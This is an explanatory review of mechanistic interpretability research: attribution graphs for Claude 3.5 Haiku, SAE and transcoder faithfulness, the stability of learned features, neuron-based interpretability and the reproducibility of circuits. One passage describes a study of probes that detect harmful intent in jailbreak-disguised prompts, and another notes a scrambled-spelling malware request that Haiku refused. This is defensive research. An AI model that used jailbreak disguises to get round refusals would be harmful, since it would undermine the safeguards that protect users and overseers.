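*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin" to the Dallas prompt. The model could identify the state and then recall its capital, or it could have memorised a link between similar sentences and "Austin". The graph contained both kinds of route. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin", and a more direct route skipped the Texas step.

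The researchers then intervened on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

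Next, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. When they inhibited "Texas" on the Dallas prompt and activated these features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap produced the specific answer that a two-step process predicts, whereas merely damaging the Texas features could have changed the answer for many reasons. The effect of inhibiting "say a capital" suggests that the answer depends on both the state and the word "capital", rather than on the California features alone. Some replacements that weren't American states needed stronger activation, possibly because they fit less well into this circuit.

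The swap shows that Haiku can use a representation of the state as an intermediate step on this prompt. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the shortcut, or that the model answers every two-step question this way. It also doesn't locate the weights that store the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the state's capital.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also traced Haiku's answer to "calc: 36+59=". One set of features tracked the approximate size of the sum, and another tracked its last digit. One feature in the second set responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it promoted answers ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for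 a number ending in 9 are suppressed, but Haiku answered 91, so this account is only approximate.

The intermediate features have a mathematical explanation. If a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, f(a, b) = p(a) + q(b), then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect sums of 5 in general. The model needs an earlier step to combine the numbers. The same would apply to a neuron in the helix account that responds to a + b.

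### How well do the graphs match the model?

Running the full replacement model without error correction is the hardest test of the features. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on about 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next word correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

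Two scores measure how much of a graph the error nodes leave unexplained. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens instead of error nodes, or 87.5 percent in the invented graph above. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs come mostly from features. On one prompt about telephone interviews, the CLT's graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 for separate transcoders. Graphs for some prompts explain much less. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led it to refuse.

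To test the edges, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the others changed in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This is good evidence for using the graphs to choose which features to test, but many individual edges could still be wrong.

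A broader test compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same small changes. One layer later, the resulting changes in their activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Even with the best rescaling, the replacement model's prediction would leave about 36 percent (1 − 0.8²) of the squared change unexplained. The measured error was about 40 percent and grew considerably over later layers.

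The successful interventions in the case studies are weaker confirmation than their number suggests. If a graph contains a chain A → B → C, inhibiting A with attention frozen almost has to weaken B, because the researchers calculated that edge from the same fixed weights. The real tests are the effects on C and the model's answer. For the Dallas prompt, the answer's change to "Sacramento" is therefore more informative than the drop in "Texas" when "Dallas" is inhibited. The researchers also usually tried each intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and often had to push features well below zero to change the answer.

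A graph can also omit the reason for an answer if that reason is an inactive feature. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph includes only active features. The researchers found the inactive features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

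Lindsey, Gurnee and their co-authors estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Why does a head attend to one word and not another?

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph connects "Sally" features at the first "Sally" directly to the answer. This edge shows that attention copied the name, but not why the heads attended to "Sally", which is the main thing an account of an induction circuit has to explain. The graph leaves this out because it treats the attention scores as constants inside the edge's weight. The same problem affects multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows the model copying the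 letter "B" but not how it picked the right option.

Anthropic's earlier attempts to learn features for attention didn't explain where heads attended. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders whose features could move between tokens, but these reused the original model's attention scores. Their SAEs on the outputs of attention layers described only what the heads wrote.

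Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a method in July 2025 that breaks up the scores themselves. Before the softmax, a head's score for a query position q and a key position k is

score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

Using SAEs, they write each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. If the query-side features have activations a_i and directions u_i, and the key-side features have activations b_j and directions v_j, the score becomes

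score = Σ_ij a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms involving biases and errors

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of features. For example, if a_i is 2, b_j is 1.5 and the expression in brackets is 1, the pair adds 3 to the score.

When the aunt in the prompt is called Mary Sue, the text ends in "Aunt Mary", so the model has to attend to "Sue". Two kinds of pair contributed strongly. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

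| | Key at "Sue": "token after Mary" | Key at "Sue": "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| Query at "Mary": "Mary" | 3 | 0.1 |
| Query at "Mary": "name of an aunt or uncle" | 0.1 | 2 |

The first pair is the standard induction match, while the second picks out a particular kind of name. Both increase the score for "Sue", and the mixed pairs add little. This may be one reason the standard account of induction heads explained so little of their effect on ordinary text, though a few prompts in Haiku are not enough to establish this.

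To link the scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge. They place SAE features at every layer, because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers an edge crosses. The drawback of using SAEs instead of transcoders is that effects passing through MLP layers are no longer linear.

In the Sally prompt, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what selected heads could match at "Sally". The model then predicted typical names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the remaining heads. Presumably the remaining heads compensate when their attention isn't frozen, as in the self-repair experiments.

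The method also showed, unexpectedly, that when Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that Haiku recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

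A decomposed score only partly explains attention, because the softmax compares the scores at all positions. A token that scores 5 will receive most of the attention if the other scores are near zero, but very little if another token scores 9. Researchers have to look for these competing tokens by hand. The method also misses whatever the features fail to capture. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it identified "correct answer" features that direct attention to 1945, but error nodes hid much of how the model had recognised the date.

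### Testing the method on a known circuit

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to GPT-2 small's greater-than task, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In the original study of this task, Hanna and others had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

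Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, an average of 79 of which were active per token. Its token accuracy was 59 percent. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt and selected the features that most influenced the ten most likely answers. They then varied the starting year and calculated which answers each feature directly promoted.

| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Answers it promotes |
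|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Almost any | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |

The first two features are useful for the task, and the method found them without the specially designed interventions used in the original study. But feature 425104 would promote 62 even after a starting year of 90, and feature 402486 often promotes the wrong answers. The feature for even numbers is also surprising, because whether a year is even has nothing to do with whether it is later. In ordinary text, this feature activates before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".

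This is only a partial replication, because the CLT contains relevant features but they look more like a mixture of fixed preferences and special cases than the comparison that Hanna and others described. One likely reason is that Goodfire selected all of them from a single prompt, which favours features specific to years near 11. Selecting features across many starting years might recover a cleaner circuit. Goodfire also considered each feature's direct effect separately and did not test what happens when the features are removed.

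### Open tools

Anthropic's models are closed, but other researchers can now make attribution graphs for open ones. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, describe three main tools:

- Circuit Tracer is a library for models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. It works with both separate transcoders and CLTs.
- Attribute is a separate library from EleutherAI that supports CLTs.
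- Neuronpedia is a website where people can make and explore graphs without their own hardware. Users had generated over 7,000 by the time of the group's report.

A version of the Dallas prompt gave a similar graph in Gemma 2 2B, with a Texas step alongside shortcuts. The group also compared designs on GPT-2 and found that CLTs generally did better than separate transcoders with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically better. To best balance detail and readability, they recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. At that point, nobody had reproduced the July 2025 attention method on open models.

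All these tools trace one prompt at a time. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds two numbers in general. The group describes merging graphs from many prompts as an open problem.

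## Are learned features the right units?

Training SAEs and transcoders doesn't test whether their features are the units the model computes with, and the correct units aren't known for any language model. An attribution graph built from the wrong features could therefore look tidy and still misdescribe the computation.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A direct test of an SAE is to replace one of the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Researchers often report the result as

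Loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L is the model's average prediction error, and L_zero is the error after setting the activation to zero. If L_zero is 12, L_SAE is 3.2 and L_model is 3.0, the SAE recovers 8.8/9, or about 98 percent. That sounds nearly perfect, but mainly because zeroing the activation does so much damage.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* expresses the remaining error as an equivalent loss of training computing power. Prediction error falls slowly as that computing power grows. If a tenfold increase lowered the error by 0.2, a model whose error rose by 0.2 with the SAE would predict no better than one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A commenter agreed but noted that converting error into computing power is difficult in practice, and guessed that SAEs could be useful tools even if the equivalent loss is large.

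A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its input well without learning the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

### Same data, different features

If a model had one true set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the features in each pair one to one to maximise average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a similarity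 of at least 0.7 in each.

In Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features found in just one SAE. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

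Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would probably not have found the first feature.

The amount of disagreement depends on the SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose cite earlier overlaps of more than 90 percent in GPT-2. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with a penalty on activity. Most of Paulo and Belrose's used TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations and proved less stable. Overlap also fell with SAE size and increased with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way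 to divide up activation space, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defended SAE features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an SAE trained with a different seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial text patterns.

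They also argue that unstable features can reflect something real. Suppose a model uses every direction in a plane about equally often. One SAE might cover the plane with features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reproduce any point in the plane. But the closest features in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose's test would count none as shared, even though both SAEs represent the same plane.

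This reply makes the low overlap less worrying for an SAE's overall accuracy, but it is less reassuring for circuits, because their nodes are individual features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Before relying on a node in an attribution graph, a researcher could retrain the features with another seed and check whether a similar node reappears.

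### Simple probes often detect concepts better

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts were disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The team trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

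An ordinary linear probe on the residual stream scored above 0.999 on the new tricks, where the score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature fit even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse on new ones. This surprised the team, who had expected a few meaningful features to be more robust than a probe that could use the whole activation.

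Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions, which lowered the score on new prompts by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the retrained ones. The SAEs had therefore discarded some information about harmful intent. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among several.

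Kantamneni and Engels (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They compared detectors on tasks with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, where one might expect meaningful features to help most. SAEs performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to whether an SAE is useful for such tasks.

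Defenders of SAEs can reply that a probe finds only what somebody has already labelled, whereas an SAE can reveal something unexpected. For example, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probes, so the SAEs contributed to the probes' success. However, Kantamneni and Engels were able to find similar data flaws with simpler methods.

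It is also unclear whether the failure means the features are flawed. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a basic concept for the model, so even perfect features would not isolate it. A probe that detects harmful intent also doesn't show how the model computed it. The results are strong evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labelled examples are available, but much weaker evidence against using features to trace a computation.

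### A quantity along a curve

Some of the difficulty may come from assuming that a model represents each thing as a separate direction. The helix for numbers is an exception. Anthropic researchers reported another in October 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, and they found that it represents this count along a curve.

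Unlike a single direction, a curve lets the model pick out a particular character count with a dot product. On a circle, for example, the dot product with the direction for 40 characters peaks at 40 and falls on either side. If the model instead stored the count as a distance along a straight line, any dot product with the activation would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant as the count grew, so none could peak at 40.

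An SAE has to approximate the curve with a list of features. It might learn one for counts around 30, another for counts around 40, and so on. A count of 34 would partly activate both of these. The list can locate each point quite accurately, but it presents one quantity as many concepts and doesn't show that 40 comes between 30 and 50. An SAE trained with another seed might have features around 25, 35 and 45 instead. The two SAEs would have different features but describe the same curve, much as in the example of the plane.

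In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) treats such cases mainly as a problem of simplicity. A long list of features can describe a curve accurately, but it makes the model harder to understand. He is more worried about descriptions that are wrong.

### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP layer's output by a different method from the layer's own, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list in different ways. Olah calls this a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, which is different from the faithfulness score for circuits.

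His toy model replaces each entry of a vector with its absolute value, using two neurons per entry:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Transcoders trained on random, sparse inputs learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made the input p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...) appear in about 5 percent of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised p as a whole and wrote all three ones at once. The original model treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model hadn't. The penalty on activity encouraged this, because handling p takes three active features with the model's own method but only one with the memorised feature.

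The two methods respond differently to small changes. If the first entry of p rises slightly, the original model changes only the first output, but the memorised feature changes all three. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the matrices of how much each output changes with each input, and this removed the memorised feature. He describes the work as very preliminary and expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, because superposition adds small effects to the Jacobian that aren't worth modelling.

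Olah points out that a transcoder can stray only so far, because it has to match the model again after every layer. A CLT has more freedom, since its early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, published in February 2026, demonstrated the result in a two-layer network built by hand. The network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

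e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 otherwise. The same is true of g and h for c and d. The sum therefore reaches 2, and i becomes 1, only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, yet none of its second-layer features were ever active. Instead, four first-layer features each recognised one of the four inputs that lead to a 1 and wrote the answer directly. For example, such a feature could be

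ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15. The table compares the original network with a shortcut made of four features like this one.

| Test | Original i | Shortcut i |
|---|---|---|
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Input (1, −1, 1, −1), with e, f, g and h blocked before the second layer | 0 | 1 |
| Input (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), which is not one of the 16 | 1 | 0 |

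On the 16 training inputs, the two are indistinguishable. An attribution graph built from this CLT would connect the inputs directly to the answer and omit the step in which the network compares each pair.

The usual sparsity penalty favours such shortcuts because it depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would have a total length of 4. Extending an early feature therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new one later.

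The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also examined how Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" in a list of verbs from a standard software licence. Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the CLT could be right about this prompt, but memorisation makes it hard to explain why suppressing the verb features had this effect.

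This bias leaves steps out of the graph rather than adding false ones, so it gives little reason to doubt the "Texas" step in Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt. Interventions on the original model also support that step. The direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is less certain, because it could partly be a shortcut that the CLT introduced. Interventions can reveal a missing step, but only if a researcher thinks to test something that the graph doesn't show.

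### The case for the model's own neurons

If learned features cause these problems, researchers could return to neurons. They largely gave up on neurons because many seemed polysemantic, responding to several unrelated things, which was mainly explained by superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. It comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in the subject. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company.

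Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. The figures count a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", because the two can mean different things.

| What the pole responds to | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

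He explains most apparent polysemanticity by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends to cases related to the ones it already handles, and repeated extensions can leave it detecting something very different from what it first detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

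He also reinterprets a famous neuron in the early image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, because it also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer seemed interpretable at first, but after changes to the architecture that kept its size and training data the same, he found that 99 to 100 percent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but not the neurons for combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict.

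The improvement over earlier work is hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Sampling error is only about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference, but better tools and a different standard can. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7 and 90 percent figures are not directly comparable.

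Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researcher considers. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to his supporters' hats and to people connected with him. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

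Nanda also objects, in the Hindustan Times article, that understanding some of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture. A neuron could have a harmless meaning by itself and a different role in combination with others, which is a serious problem for using neurons as units of a circuit. The audits cover what makes each neuron respond, but not whether a concept is confined to one neuron. Even if each neuron had one main job, a model could spread "German" over 50 neurons for particular cities, names and foods, and a researcher would still have to identify the combination.

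The essay weakens one argument for superposition, though polysemantic neurons were never conclusive evidence for it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several features whose directions are all at right angles, if those directions don't line up with the neurons. Neurons also have some support as units from outside Goodfire, since autoencoder features rarely beat them in the MIB benchmark. A fair test of Cammarata's hypothesis would compare circuits built from neurons with circuits built from features, using the same interventions on prompts that neither method had used.

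### Dividing up the weights

Another approach is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

As in the curvature method, each piece reads one input direction, v_i, and writes one output direction, u_i. Training optimises the pieces so that, on any given prompt, all but a few can be removed without changing the output. On the Merkel prompt, one piece might read the direction for Merkel and write the one for German. Because the pieces add up to the model's weights, there is no separate network that could compute the answer differently.

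But different sets of pieces can have the same sum. For instance, the 2 × 2 identity matrix is the sum of one piece that copies (1, 0) and another that copies (0, 1), but it is also the sum of pieces that copy (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Researchers have to choose between such decompositions by how few pieces each prompt needs, so it is again unclear whether another training run would find the same units.

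The pieces also need grouping, since one mechanism may use several of them. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an informal experiment at Goodfire, Mayner compared ways to group them. Grouping pieces that mattered on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms better than grouping them by their effects on the output's gradients, which he had predicted would work best. The language model he used had 67 million parameters, a tiny fraction of Qwen3-32B's. Bushnaq was still describing his June 2026 work on fine-tuning with such pieces as an exploration.

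### Training models to be simpler

Researchers can train a model to have simple parts instead of searching for them in an ordinary model. Gao and others trained transformers in which most weights are zero, then removed further parts to isolate circuits for narrow tasks. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated their main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. If so, extracting a small circuit can produce a misleading one even when the model's weights are sparse.

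In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) made attention sparse in models that others had trained. Ordinary attention gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight, because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. They added an on-off gate to each connection between tokens. The gate is open with probability σ(q_i · k_j), where q_i and k_j are the query and key, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Further training then reduced the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's prediction error.

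| Model | Prediction error before | Prediction error after | Attention connections in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

Circuits in the sparse models were also smaller. They needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges to account for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. On a copying task, the remaining heads showed the pattern of induction heads. Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to interpret, because fewer heads carried each connection between features.

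The errors in the table are logarithms, so the increases mean that the average probability of the right next token (a geometric mean) fell by about 2 percent in GPT-2 and 5 percent in OLMo. By Bushnaq's argument, making up for even such small increases through training could take a lot of computing power.

The sparse OLMo is also a different model from the original. Draye and colleagues trained it both to imitate the original's predictions and to use fewer connections, and it kept similar scores on standard tests. But two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, as the toy transcoders show. The smaller circuits describe how the sparse OLMo works, and anyone who wants to explain the original would have to test them there. Someone who can choose between the models could use the sparse one instead.

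## Does a circuit depend on how it was found?

Even in a model that nobody has altered, a circuit reflects the researcher's choices, such as the prompts and the ablation, as well as the weights. If another reasonable choice gives a different circuit, the first one may not be the model's mechanism. Researchers have tested this by changing four things:

| What changes | What a different result would suggest |
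|---|---|
| The sample of prompts, but not their type | The edge scores are too noisy, or the sample is too small |
| The variant of the task | The model handles the variants differently |
| The ablation or the scoring method | The circuit partly reflects the method |
| The circuit itself, replaced by a rival that works as well | The evidence does not single out one circuit |

Most of these studies measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56.

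### New samples of the same prompts

An edge's score is an average over prompts, so it has a margin of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this error in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small separately on each prompt to get exact effects. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

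They then drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran EAP-IG on each. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B). The overlap was 0.79 when they generated new prompts and 0.80 when they reworded the old ones. This ordering is odd, because one would expect new prompts to change the circuit at least as much as resampled ones. The averages may not be fully comparable, since they did not reword the prompts for one task.

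Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) found much more stable circuits when they studied animacy in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They used pairs of prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. They measured the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus that of over 400 nouns for things. In each of four models, they ran EAP-IG on 500 pairs and kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85 percent.

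Repeating the search with three random samples of pairs produced circuits that overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Circuits of the same size made of random edges scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower on faithfulness.

Circuit size probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The animacy circuits contained between 1.7 and 13 percent of a model's edges, while Méloux and colleagues list Llama circuits of only 3 to 33 edges. Replacing two edges in a seven-edge circuit reduces its overlap with the original to 5/9, or 0.56. The animacy prompts also followed a single template, and Punzo and colleagues searched only on pairs that the model got right by a clear margin. Edge scores probably varied less on such uniform prompts.

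Researchers can also discard the unstable edges. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run the search on many random subsets of the prompts. They include an edge if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise leave it undecided. If each run drops each prompt with probability p, the decision to include or exclude an edge provably stays the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where

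r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and a change means adding, removing or replacing one prompt. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. (Because the researchers estimate the shares from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level.) On tasks in GPT-2 small, the method used up to 80 percent fewer edges with no loss of accuracy. But five changes are few in a dataset of several hundred prompts, and the guarantee doesn't apply to a different ablation or task variant.

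### Variants of the task

A stable circuit can still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks, addition and identifying which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and kept the top 5 percent of edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
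| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two separate circuits barely work on each other's task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms. Yet the mixed circuit does at least as well on both tasks as the separate ones. Of its edges, 28 percent appeared in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit and 2 percent in neither. Five percent of this model's edges is about 80,000, which is plenty to contain two mechanisms. Someone who saw only the scores of 0.92 and 0.70 could conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

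A single task can contain the same kind of mixture as addition and boxes, and this is easier to do by accident. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the tested variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

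| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the other name (IOI) | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because the circuit that transfers may contain all of the other circuit plus extra parts. Some failures to transfer were large, though. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for finding the first object in the list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. This fits the account by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which the mix of retrieval signals depends on the object's position.

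Overlap predicted transfer poorly. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one direction and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

The animacy circuits also transferred unevenly. When Punzo and colleagues took sentence beginnings from another dataset but kept the same answer nouns, the circuits chose correctly on 70 to 95 percent of prompts in three models and 33 percent in Qwen 3. When they kept the original beginnings but used named people and things as answers, the circuits were right on 69 to 89 percent. When they changed both, the circuits were right on 5 to 52 percent, although the full models were right on 84 to 94 percent.

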